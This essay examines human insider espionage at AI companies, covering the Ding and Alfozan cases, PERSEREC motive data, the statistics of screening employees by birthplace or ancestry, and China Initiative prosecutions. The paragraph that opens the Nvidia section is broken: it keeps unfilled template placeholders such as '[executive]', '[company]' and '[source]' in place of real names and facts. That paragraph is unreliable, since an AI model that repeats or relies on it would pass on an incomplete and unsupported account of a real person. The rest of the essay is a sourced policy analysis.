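Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centers. From the spring of 2022 to the spring of 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The case therefore concerned the technology used to train large models rather than the weights of a finished model.

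While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese technology company that offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

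Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

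The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, all linked to a start-up program that had invested in Zhisuan.

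The espionage counts failed because of the timing of the evidence. Under the economic espionage law, the thief must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Chhabria had ruled earlier when he refused to dismiss the charges (Courthouse News also reported that order). The prosecution's evidence of Ding's intent or knowledge came mostly from September and October 2023, when he was seeking work with government-controlled bodies but had already finished uploading the files.

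In June, Judge Chhabria told prosecutors that Ding's actions in the fall of 2023 were weak proof of what he intended that April, Courthouse News reported. The prosecutors answered that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022, and that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. In his August ruling he called Ding's thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description hurt the prosecution, because a disorganized theft is poor evidence of a plan to serve a government.

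PERSEREC's coders similarly try to record the motive a person had when the spying began. In Ding's case, the best evidence from that time concerns a job. Prosecutors themselves said that a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him when he started copying files.

The evidence of patriotism is later and weaker. At the end of 2023 Ding applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ex-Google Engineer Guilty of Stealing AI Secrets for China*, he wrote that he planned to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" equal to the international level. At the trial, prosecutors pointed out that his presentations to investors also stressed that AI was a national priority in China, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).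 He may have been sincere, but people who want a government's money usually say they share its goals, so he would probably have written much the same things if he had cared only about his company.

A person can also intend to benefit a government without being loyal to it. A contractor who sells trucks to an army intends the army to have them, but may only want the money. Chhabria made this distinction in an earlier ruling, quoted by PYMNTS, that allowed the espionage charges to go ahead. He thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing".

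The appeal can't settle Ding's motive. If the Justice Department wins, the verdict will mean that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, which fits ambition as well as patriotism. If it loses, he may still have felt some loyalty that nobody could prove. On the public evidence, a researcher using PERSEREC's categories would probably rank money first and recognition second, with divided loyalties a lesser motive at most.

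Ding's lawyers failed to persuade the jury that no evidence showed he had meant to use the documents for either his start-up or the Chinese government. One of them argued that he had apparently spent months planning things and never carried them out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2025 after working at Meta. Prosecutors accuse him of planting a recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, but no court has decided whether he did. He faces one federal count, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026).

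The Saudi OpenAI employee who was arrested was not charged with espionage. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), a digest of several newspapers' reports, cites a mid-October Washington Post report that the government had not said whether he was acting alone or for a foreign government. The Justice Department section that handles spy cases is helping with the case, which suggests that officials are at least considering a foreign role.

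On October 19 a judge ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia that month (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). By late November he was out on bond, and his lawyer said he "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

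Prosecutors made these allegations to show that he might flee. If they are true, someone in the Saudi state was helping his family travel, and it would be reasonable to ask why. But they wouldn't show whether he planted the device or, if he did, whether he acted out of loyalty, for a reward or under pressure.

A Middle East expert who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post thought the Saudi government was almost certainly involved in Alfozan's case, but doubted that patriotism was enough of a motive: "No one does this, not even for patriotism, without getting paid." This is one person's guess about Alfozan, and it is too strong as a general rule, because Herbig counted 24 Americans who spied from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for money.

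About a month before his arrest, Alfozan also said in an Arabic podcast that he and other Saudi professionals in Silicon Valley had formed a group to advise Saudi organizations, including the national social insurance agency. PERSEREC's coders would record this as a foreign connection. It is weak evidence of anything worse, since he discussed it in public and people who work abroad often advise institutions in their home countries. His lawyer says he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*).

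### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

In [month and year], [executive], then chief executive of [company], admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. According to [source], US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited the woman, an executive at [second company], and press reports say that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. [Company]'s board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security.

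The reported suspicion is about Alice Huang's actions, and Ma reports no accusation that Jensen Huang knowingly gave China anything. If he did let something slip, the closest case in PERSEREC's files would be Donald Keyser, the State Department official who fell for a Taiwanese intelligence officer. Herbig listed ingratiation first among Keyser's motives. Nothing here suggests that Jensen Huang is loyal to China. The officials believe an intelligence service recruited Alice Huang, but that doesn't explain her motive either, because such services use money and threats as well as appeals to patriotism.

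Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that an approach to an executive may start at a conference or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. By the time a security officer objects, the executive "may already be emotionally invested". An employer looking only for people with strong feelings about another country would miss this kind of approach.

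### Two cases with less evidence of motive

A federal grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says that confidential data went to unauthorized locations, including Iran. Even if these accusations are true, a file's destination is poor evidence of why someone sent it. Someone might send files to a country because they have a relative, a job or another computer there, and not to help its government.

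In another dispute, the alleged beneficiary was an American rival rather than a foreign government. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI, alleging that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had stolen xAI's secrets while moving to OpenAI. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

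None of these five cases has established that anyone acted from loyalty to a state, but that is only weak evidence that nationalist insiders are rare at AI companies. Spies who act from conviction may take longer to catch. Manuel Rocha, the American ambassador who worked for Cuba, went undetected for more than 40 years, and OpenAI has existed for only 11. Companies also have reasons to dismiss an employee they suspect without telling anyone. Even if courts had settled all five cases, they would be too few to estimate how common any motive is.

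### Do foreign states target AI companies?

There is stronger evidence that states want AI companies' technology. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the hearing as a warning that AI laboratories were becoming a target for foreign spies.

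The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said after Alfozan's arrest that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "are realities" that companies should be wary of. Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor who studies intelligence, told the New York Times that she expected more cases because these companies are so important. A former CIA official told CNBC anonymously that the OpenAI case was probably "the tip of the iceberg".

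All of this concerns how much foreign governments want AI companies' secrets. A government that badly wants a set of model weights can bribe an engineer, threaten an engineer's parents, plant a false applicant or break into the network from abroad. Herbig noted in 2017 that foreign governments could already steal controlled information directly across networks, "threatening to make spies obsolete". The hearing is a good reason for AI companies to protect their secrets, but it isn't evidence that a thief would be motivated by patriotism.

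### From PERSEREC's spies to AI employees

Divided loyalties were the strong motive of 36 percent of recent spies in PERSEREC's 2017 report. For several reasons, we can't infer from this figure that about a third of the spies at AI companies would act from loyalty to another state.

The "divided loyalties" category is too broad to measure nationalism because it includes commitment to a cause, which in the 2008 figures seemed about as common as attachment to a country or people. Cuba also had an outsized influence on the figures. If divided loyalties were the strong motive for all six members of the Cuban spy ring Red Avispa in the database, the share among the other 61 recent spies is 30 percent (18 of 61). Cuba has a capable intelligence service, but it is an unlikely customer for a stolen frontier AI model.

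The database covers only US citizens, so it would exclude Ding and Alfozan regardless of any court's decision. AI companies employ many foreign nationals. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens.

Loyalty may be a more common motive among foreign nationals who spy than among American spies, since someone who helps his own country does not have to see himself as a traitor. But coercion may also be more common among them. Eftimiades, the former intelligence officer who collected cases of Chinese espionage, found that China threatens its citizens with punishment at home to get them to help. The finding that 74 percent of recent naturalized spies had divided loyalties can't be extended to foreign nationals, because it is based on 23 people who had become Americans.

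**Most of the material was government secrets.** Classic espionage accounts for 78 percent of the recent cohort. Someone with a secret assessment of Peru's army has few customers other than governments, but code and chip designs are valuable to rivals, to investors and to the thief, who can start a company with them. Ambition and money can therefore motivate theft in more ways at an AI company than at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ding's case and the allegations against Li are consistent with this.

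Kadish took documents home from a library for six years, a few at a time, whereas someone stealing an AI model's weights needs only one complete copy of a set of computer files. PERSEREC's picture of long spying careers, with handlers and repeated deliveries, may therefore be a poor description of this kind of theft. An engineer can also carry research ideas in his head to a new job, where it can be hard to distinguish using his experience from stealing.

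AI companies pay so well that the sums that tempted soldiers and analysts to spy would mean little to most AI engineers. Even the companies' counterintelligence staff mostly earn $200,000 to $500,000 a year, according to figures Ma cites from the data firm Revelio Labs. Only three recent spies in the 2017 report are known to have received more than $100,000.

High pay probably prevents some thefts for money, but it can't prevent all. In PERSEREC's study of stolen defense material, Jaros and colleagues inferred that greed was a more common reason than debt. Thieves also stand to gain more in AI, where a stolen design might help someone found a company worth far more than a salary.

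High pay could also make loyalty to another country look like a growing problem when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer would have ten spies over some period, five acting for money, four from loyalty and one from resentment. If good salaries stop two of the five, loyalty accounts for four of the remaining eight. Its share rises from 40 to 50 percent, although the number acting from loyalty hasn't changed. An AI company should care about the number of spies, but PERSEREC reports only each motive's share among people who were caught.

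**AI companies have no security clearances of their own.** Some vet employees strictly, but a private company cannot repeat a government background investigation, which the people in the database who held clearances had already passed. Without one, a company might hire people whom investigators would have rejected, including some with an open allegiance to another state. But 29 of the 67 recent spies had no clearance when they began spying, so this difference is smaller than it looks. PERSEREC's tables don't show whether those 29 had different motives from the rest.

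Everyone in the 2017 report began spying by 2015, and OpenAI was founded only in December of that year. The eleven later prosecutions fit the earlier pattern fairly well, but all the defendants had worked for the government, the military or a contractor.

These objections rule out using PERSEREC's percentages as estimates for AI companies. Some of its qualitative findings carry over better because they don't depend much on the employer.

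The most secure finding is that motives are mixed. Researchers coding the cases found an average of two motives per person in the recent cohort, and Ding's case also combined a job, a company and a government sponsor. An investigator may therefore be unable to classify an engineer as simply a patriot or a thief.

Many spies at AI companies probably volunteer too. Herbig reports that 60 percent of recent spies volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of the rest, or about 24 percent of all recent spies, and family or friends recruited the other 16 percent. The true share of volunteers may be lower, because volunteers are easier to catch. They most often began by contacting an embassy, and the FBI has intercepted many people that way. An AI engineer has less need to contact an embassy, because he can apply to a talent program or look for investors. Even if the share of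 volunteers is lower, a company that watches only for foreign recruiters is likely to miss many people.

Business and professional ties abroad became much more common after 1990 among native-born spies with foreign connections. AI researchers easily form such ties at conferences and through coauthored papers as a normal part of their job, so having them is a poor reason to suspect a researcher.

Herbig also suggests that globalization may loosen "allegiances of citizenship" and make people more willing to volunteer as spies. That seems plausible in an industry whose employees move between countries. But an engineer with a weak attachment to the United States may be just as weakly attached to every other country, and would then be unlikely to spy out of nationalism.

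### Foreign researchers as a risk and as an asset

Alfozan's arrest revived an argument about whether AI companies should employ so many foreigners. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that Silicon Valley had operated with "maximum openness and maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". He and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, again argued for hiring US citizens. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had written in court papers in March 2026 that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's dispute with the company.

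Mulligan had made the opposite case in April, at an event on Capitol Hill. She called foreign employees a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. She said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. She speaks for a company that wants to hire these people, and she published no ranking that others could check. But her main point doesn't depend on the exact fraction. A country that turns away a large share of the world's best researchers will have fewer to choose from, and some of those it rejects will work for its rivals.

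The two sides are partly talking about different things. Maguire is right that AI companies were slow to take spying seriously, and the fact that they have recently hired former intelligence officers suggests that they agree. But that doesn't mean they should screen employees by citizenship. A citizens-only rule would have kept Ding out of Google and Alfozan out of OpenAI, but it would also have kept out all their foreign colleagues who have never taken anything.

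PERSEREC's database can't show how many thefts such a rule would prevent, because it contains no foreign nationals for comparison. The rule would still leave the risk of espionage by US citizens, who made up all 209 people in the 2017 report.

Mulligan's proposal for faster citizenship would make more AI employees eligible for security clearances, which could help companies that do government work, and would give those employees more reason to stay. But it has a similar limit, because employers can't infer loyalty from citizenship, and some employees might become citizens while their relatives remained within reach of another government. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI employees asked one another on the company's internal messaging system whether the Trump administration would press OpenAI to stop hiring foreign nationals.

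## Would screening by birthplace or ancestry catch spies?

Screening employees by birthplace would flag some spies, but almost everyone it flagged would be innocent, and it would miss every spy born in the United States. Screening by ancestry would work even worse. Nowrasteh's count of spies since 1990 includes only five native-born Americans of Chinese descent, slightly fewer than their share of the population would predict.

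### The case for profiling

Ethnic profiling means treating a person as a greater risk because of ancestry, ethnicity or birthplace, without individual evidence. The argument for it starts from the fact that naturalized citizens were 23 of the 67 people in Herbig's 2017 report who began spying after 1990, far more than their share of the American population. Some foreign governments also look for recruits among emigrants, who speak the language and may have relatives within those governments' reach. According to *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, defenders of the Justice Department say this is why so many defendants in these cases are of Chinese descent.

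The argument then is that a security team without time to investigate everyone should start with the people most likely to be spies, much as doctors offer cancer screening to older patients first. On this view, a closer look isn't an accusation, and most people who get one may never know about it. An AI company also can't get a stolen model back, so it might accept many false alarms to prevent one theft.

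Some of this is right, but whether it justifies screening depends on how much more likely a foreign-born employee is to spy than a native-born one, and on how rare spying is. PERSEREC's reports give neither figure.

### How much likelier?

If naturalized citizens make up a share *n* of the people who had an opportunity to spy, their rate of spying divided by the native-born rate is (23/*n*) ÷ (44/(1 − *n*)). This ratio depends almost entirely on *n*, which nobody has measured.

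| Assumed naturalized share of people with access | Naturalized rate compared with native-born rate |
|---|---|
| 8% | 6.0 times |
| 12% | 3.8 times |
| 20% | 2.1 times |
| 34% | 1.0 (no difference) |

The same 67 cases could therefore mean that naturalized citizens spy at six times the native-born rate or at the same rate. Even if *n* were known and the 67 were a random sample of spies, chance alone could easily make the calculated ratio 1.7 times too high or too low.

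Nowrasteh, who directs immigration studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, compared spies with the whole population. He compiled a list of 1,485 spies from PERSEREC's data, court records, government announcements and news reports. He estimated that a foreign-born person had a 1 in 2.2 million chance per year of being identified as a spy, nearly six times the 1 in 13.1 million chance for a native-born person.

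His definition of spying is very broad. More than half of the 1,485 people it covers had broken arms export laws, and 281 of those had supplied people in Mexico, mostly drug cartels or other criminals. Even without the arms cases, the foreign-born rate is still almost five times the native-born rate.

The figures for China are the best evidence that defenders of profiling have. People born in China made up 12.4 percent of all the spies, 16 times their share of the population by Nowrasteh's calculation. Their rate of spying was about 32 times that of native-born Americans.

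But an employer needs to know the rate of spying among people who could steal something, and Nowrasteh's comparison group includes children, retired people and tourists. People born in China are about 0.8 percent of that group. If they held, to take a hypothetical figure, 8 percent of the jobs that give access to valuable technology, their share of the spies would be only about one and a half times their share of those jobs. The correction could be large in a field that recruits heavily from Chinese graduates.

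Nowrasteh notes that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries, and that investigators who focus on one country's spies will find more of them and perhaps fewer of other countries'. He counted 17 China-born spies in the 14 years to 2003 and 167 in the 16 years after. Spying for China probably grew, but so did the effort to find it, and we can't tell from the count how much of the increase came from each.

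One of his coding rules also makes the link between birthplace and loyalty look stronger. He assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their home countries unless there was evidence otherwise, and he counted a theft as benefiting a country if the thief used it to start a company there. Under that rule, Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, would count as a spy for China whatever he thought of its government.

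Even at face value, these rates are tiny. Someone born in China had about a 1 in 404,000 chance per year of being identified as a spy. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such employees would expect one case about every 400 years. If the true rate among AI engineers were 100 times higher, the company would expect one case about every four years, and in a typical year at least 999 of the 1,000 employees would be innocent.

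### What a screen would catch

A hypothetical AI laboratory has 3,000 native-born and 2,000 foreign-born employees. In this example, 1 in 10,000 native-born employees is a spy, and the rate for foreign-born employees is five times as high, close to Nowrasteh's ratio.

| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Assumed chance of spying | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
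| Expected spies | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the laboratory flags all 2,000 foreign-born employees, it can expect to flag one spy and about 1,999 people who are not spies. It also misses 0.3 of the 1.3 expected spies, or 23 percent. If foreign-born employees spy at only twice the native-born rate, the laboratory can expect to flag 0.4 of a spy and miss 43 percent of the expected total.

The flag is also a weak signal. A flagged person is less than twice as likely to be a spy as an employee picked at random, because foreign-born employees are 40 percent of this workforce and their high rate pulls up the average. The flag would be even less useful at a company with a larger share of foreign-born employees.

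Investigators would still have to look into everyone flagged, and they sometimes make mistakes. If investigators exposed 80 percent of spies and wrongly implicated 1 percent of innocent people, investigating all 2,000 would on average expose 0.8 of a spy and implicate 20 innocent employees, or 25 innocent employees for every spy exposed.

Conduct can be a far stronger signal. Suppose that half of all spies, and 1 in 200 innocent employees, move large numbers of confidential files to a personal account. A search for that behavior would flag about 25 people in the laboratory, who would include 0.65 spies on average. About 1 in 40 of those flagged would be a spy, compared with 1 in 2,000 under the birthplace screen, and the search would also work on native-born employees. These numbers are also invented, but the Ding case suggests the contrast is realistic. Google presumably knew his nationality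 when it hired him, and that didn't prevent the theft. His mass uploads of internal documents set him apart from his colleagues.

The cancer comparison also fails because a foreign intelligence service, unlike age, can react to a screening program. If it learns that a company watches immigrants, it can recruit someone else. Chinese intelligence already recruits native-born Americans. Nowrasteh lists Kevin Mallory and Ron Hansen, two former intelligence officers who worked for China, as native-born. Of the six people in the later China cases described above, only the sailor Jinchao Wei is known to have been born in mainland China.

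Losing a model would do enormous harm, which is a good reason to guard against every possible thief. Screening by birthplace or ancestry would leave a quarter of the expected thieves unexamined, and a company that fears even one theft can hardly accept that. The money would be better spent on controls that stop anyone from copying the model.

### Ancestry is weaker than birthplace

Birthplace is more closely connected than ancestry to what could make a person useful to a foreign intelligence service, such as relatives or a former employer abroad. A grandchild of immigrants may have no such ties.

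In Nowrasteh's data, 192 spies were ethnically Chinese. Of these, 184 were born in China and five in the United States. Native-born Americans of Chinese descent made up 0.9 percent of native-born spies and, by his estimate, 1.1 percent of the population. A 1.1 percent share of native-born spies would have been six or seven people, so the difference is far too small to show that this group is less likely to spy. But there is also no sign that it is overrepresented, even though John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, had described a persistent Chinese effort to recruit Americans of Chinese descent.

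The data also show what an ancestry screen would add. Of the 276 people who spied for China, only six were ethnically Chinese but born elsewhere. Extending a screen from birthplace to ancestry would therefore have covered six more spies in 30 years, and would have put every other Chinese American under suspicion. It would still have missed 99 of the 276, including 58 white Americans born in the United States. (Nowrasteh counts Taiwanese as a separate ethnic group. They account for 19 of the 99, and some screens would have included them.)

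### What happened when prosecutors concentrated on China

No American employer has published the results of screening by ethnicity. The closest large-scale comparison is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage that Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched on November 1, 2018. It targeted a foreign government rather than an ethnic group, but most of the people it charged were of Chinese descent.

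The effort grew quickly. According to Lewis's *Criminalizing China*, the FBI's director spoke of about a thousand investigations into Chinese technology theft in February 2020 and of more than 2,000 linked to the Chinese government that June. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) counts 148 people charged under the initiative. About 130 of them were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the initiative's 77 known cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. By December 2021, about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, a figure that is low partly because some cases were still open.

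Some of the spying was real. The initiative took credit for the Mallory and Hansen cases, and prosecutors also convicted a married couple, Yu Zhou and Li Chen, of stealing a children's hospital's trade secrets for China. The couple lost their American citizenship in 2026 (Razdan, 2026, *‘Lack of moral character’*).

Other cases concerned paperwork. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of failing to disclose enough about his ties to China in grant applications. They charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. None of the charges was for spying, but Chen has said that "in the end, you're treated like a spy." A federal court dismissed all the charges on January 20, 2022, and the Biden administration ended the China Initiative soon afterwards.

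Universities were an odd place to look for economic espionage. Kim (2021) found in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* that only 3 percent of cases under the Act alleged theft from research institutions. Academics advance by publishing their results, so most have few secrets to steal.

### The case against Xiaoxing Xi

The best-documented false accusation came before the initiative. Xiaoxing Xi, who moved to the United States from China in 1989 and became a citizen, studied superconductors and chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. He did not know that anyone suspected him until May 2015, when a dozen FBI agents with assault rifles and bulletproof vests arrested him at his house.

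Prosecutors said that Xi had sent Chinese researchers the design of a secret device called a pocket heater, to help China's superconductor research. They charged him with four counts of wire fraud. Temple put him on leave, removed him as chairman and barred him from speaking with certain colleagues.

Prosecutors took months to show Xi their main evidence, an email from his account with blueprints attached. The blueprints showed a device other than a pocket heater, and because it was patented, anyone could look up the design. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in September 2015, after confirming that Xi had shared nothing secret.

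*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* argues that such cases arise when prosecutors file charges before anyone with the right expertise has checked the evidence. If agents had shown Xi the blueprints first, he could have directed them to the patent office. An investigator who already suspects a Chinese-born physicist can see something sinister in an email to colleagues in China that another physicist would recognize as ordinary. An AI company's security team could make the same mistake with a shared dataset or a joint paper.

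### Were defendants of Chinese descent more often innocent?

Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act to see how often mistakes like the one in Xi's case happen. Court records don't give a defendant's race, so he inferred it from names, and checked ambiguous ones such as Lee and Park against news stories and social media. He called defendants "possibly innocent" if a jury acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if they admitted only to making false statements.

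In Kim's first study, 21 percent of defendants with Chinese names were possibly innocent, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. This gap is based on few people. Ten Chinese-named defendants were possibly innocent, and at the Western rate there would have been about five. Kim also used a one-sided statistical test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one.

Kim's 2021 update, produced with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, covers 276 defendants charged from 1996 to 2020. The gap had widened to 25 percent versus 11 percent. The word "possibly" is necessary in both studies because prosecutors sometimes drop charges against a guilty person when the person agrees to testify or a judge has excluded the key evidence.

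Neither comparison shows whether prosecutors were prejudiced. They might have charged more people of Chinese descent because more of them were stealing secrets. Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, tried to separate the two explanations with an outcome test, a method from economics. If prosecutors apply the same standard of evidence to everyone, they may charge one group more often, but those charges should hold up in court about as often as anyone else's. If they accept weaker evidence against that group, a larger share of its cases will fail.

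Among defendants whose cases had closed, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30 percent) had their cases dismissed or were acquitted, compared with 39 of the 215 others (18 percent).

The test needs a strong assumption, because averages can mislead if one group has more clear-cut cases. In Fang and Li's model, people deciding whether to steal secrets know how likely prosecutors are to charge someone like them. If cases against one kind of suspect succeeded unusually often, prosecutors would bring more of them, which would deter thieves of that kind until the success rate fell to everyone else's level. Few engineers seem likely to calculate like this. However, Fang and Li got similar results from a smaller set of borderline cases, which gives the test some support. Cases involving China may also simply be harder to prove, since some of the evidence and witnesses are abroad.

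The comparison also depends on how fugitives are counted. Fang and Li left out 33 defendants who were at large, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If all 33 were guilty, the failure rates would be 24 percent for Chinese-named defendants and 17 percent for others, and the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 7. But flight doesn't prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment in 2008. She returned to face trial after border officers in South Korea detained her, and a jury acquitted her on every count in 2014.

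Many of the missing defendants had probably never been in custody. Kim found 17 people who were abroad when prosecutors charged them, 16 of whom were of Chinese descent. Only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled.

Both lines of research reach similar conclusions and draw heavily on the same cases. They make it likely that accusations against people of Chinese descent were weaker on average. They also show that most such defendants were convicted, so theft did occur. Neither study includes Xi, because prosecutors charged him under a different law. James Mulvenon's objections to Kim's methods remain a reason for caution.

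The Justice Department issued press releases about 83 percent of the defendants with Chinese names and 51 percent of those with Western names, according to Kim. A manager who learns about trade-secret theft from the news will therefore overestimate how much of it involves Chinese employees. The alleged beneficiary was American in 42 percent of the cases in Kim's update.

### Effects on scientists

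Fear among researchers was partly deliberate. Andrew Lelling, a federal prosecutor who helped lead the China Initiative, defended official letters about scientists' foreign ties by saying "you want a little bit of fear out there". He thought fear would make people take the problem seriously.

The China Initiative may also have made some scientists of Chinese descent leave the United States. *重启“中国行动计划”？* (张, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, cites research from Princeton, Harvard and MIT that found a 75 percent rise in their departures after the initiative began. The number who left in 2021 was 2,621. The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain part of the rise, and a count of departures doesn't show why anyone left. The commentary is clearly meant to present America as closing itself off while Chinese science advances, and American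 prosecutors have made that case easier to argue.

A researcher who leaves for China can legally take along everything he or she has learned, so a policy meant to keep knowledge from China can send some of it there. It is impossible to tell from the published figures whether that loss exceeds what the initiative protected, because nobody knows how many thefts it prevented.

Pressure on Chinese scientists has returned, though not under the name China Initiative. In June 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reported that immigration lawyers and activists were complaining that the Trump administration was increasingly targeting these scientists. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", although most investigations had not yet led to formal charges, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative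 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). 张 reported that Fisher said officials now relied more on civil suits, visa cancellations and questioning at the border. Chen, the MIT professor, criticized moves in Congress to bring the program back.

Quieter methods, such as canceling visas, are harder to study because they may never lead to a verdict or a dismissal, so outsiders can't tell how often the suspicion was wrong. Kim and Fang and Li could count failures because criminal cases eventually end in one or the other.

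Between August 21 and October 2, 2026, the Justice Department also filed 40 suits to revoke the citizenship of naturalized Americans who had committed crimes. Two of the 40, Wei and a Florida technology worker named Ping Li, had been convicted of working for China. Others had been convicted of other serious offenses, according to Charles (2026), in *Convicted Chinese Spy Is Among 40 People DOJ Wants Stripped of Citizenship*. The suits followed individual convictions, so they aren't profiling, but they do mean that a naturalized spy can lose citizenship for reasons that can't apply to a native-born one.

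### When a foreign service does target a diaspora

China and other states approach people because of where their families come from, and critics of profiling sometimes understate this. But people who are likely to be approached are not necessarily likely to agree to spy.

Suppose a foreign service contacts 50 of the 2,000 foreign-born employees in the imaginary laboratory, and one agrees to help. The laboratory's best chance of finding that employee is to hear from the 49 who refused, because they know who contacted them, what the service offered and what it wanted.

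People will report a suspicious contact only if reporting seems safe. Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born government scientist, told investigators that she had last seen a former classmate in "I think, 2011". The right year was 2012, and prosecutors added a charge of making false statements. They later dropped all the charges, but she still lost her job. Anyone who knows that story has a reason to say nothing about an odd message from an old classmate. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* argues that the law on false statements can discourage honest people from talking to investigators.

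Foreign services' targeting of a group is a better reason to protect its members than to suspect them. Without listing where its employees were born, a company can teach all of them how recruiters use shared heritage, flattery or threats to relatives, and can help anyone they approach.

Wei's case shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. *DOJ Seeks to Strip US Citizenship From 2 Men* (Zhang, 2026) recounts the evidence from his trial. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a naval enthusiast contacted him on social media. Later that month Wei told another sailor that the contact was "extremely suspicious" and that he thought Chinese intelligence had noticed him. The contact wanted daily reports on which ships were in port and offered $500, and Wei recognized this as espionage.

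Wei then moved the conversation to another encrypted app and, from March, sent photographs, ship locations and technical manuals. He knew what was happening and did it anyway, so training alone would not have been enough. The Navy already knew that he was born in China. The matter might have ended before he passed anything if either he or a second sailor, who had by then heard about the approach, had reported it promptly.

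## What can an AI lab lawfully and usefully ask about foreign ties?

An American AI lab can ask its employees about second jobs, money from foreign governments and threats to their relatives, as long as it doesn't decide whom to ask based on where they come from. It can ask about citizenship or immigration status when a job involves technology under export controls. It generally can't reject applicants, or watch employees more closely, because they or their parents were born in China. Worry about espionage doesn't change this unless a federal security requirement applies to the job.

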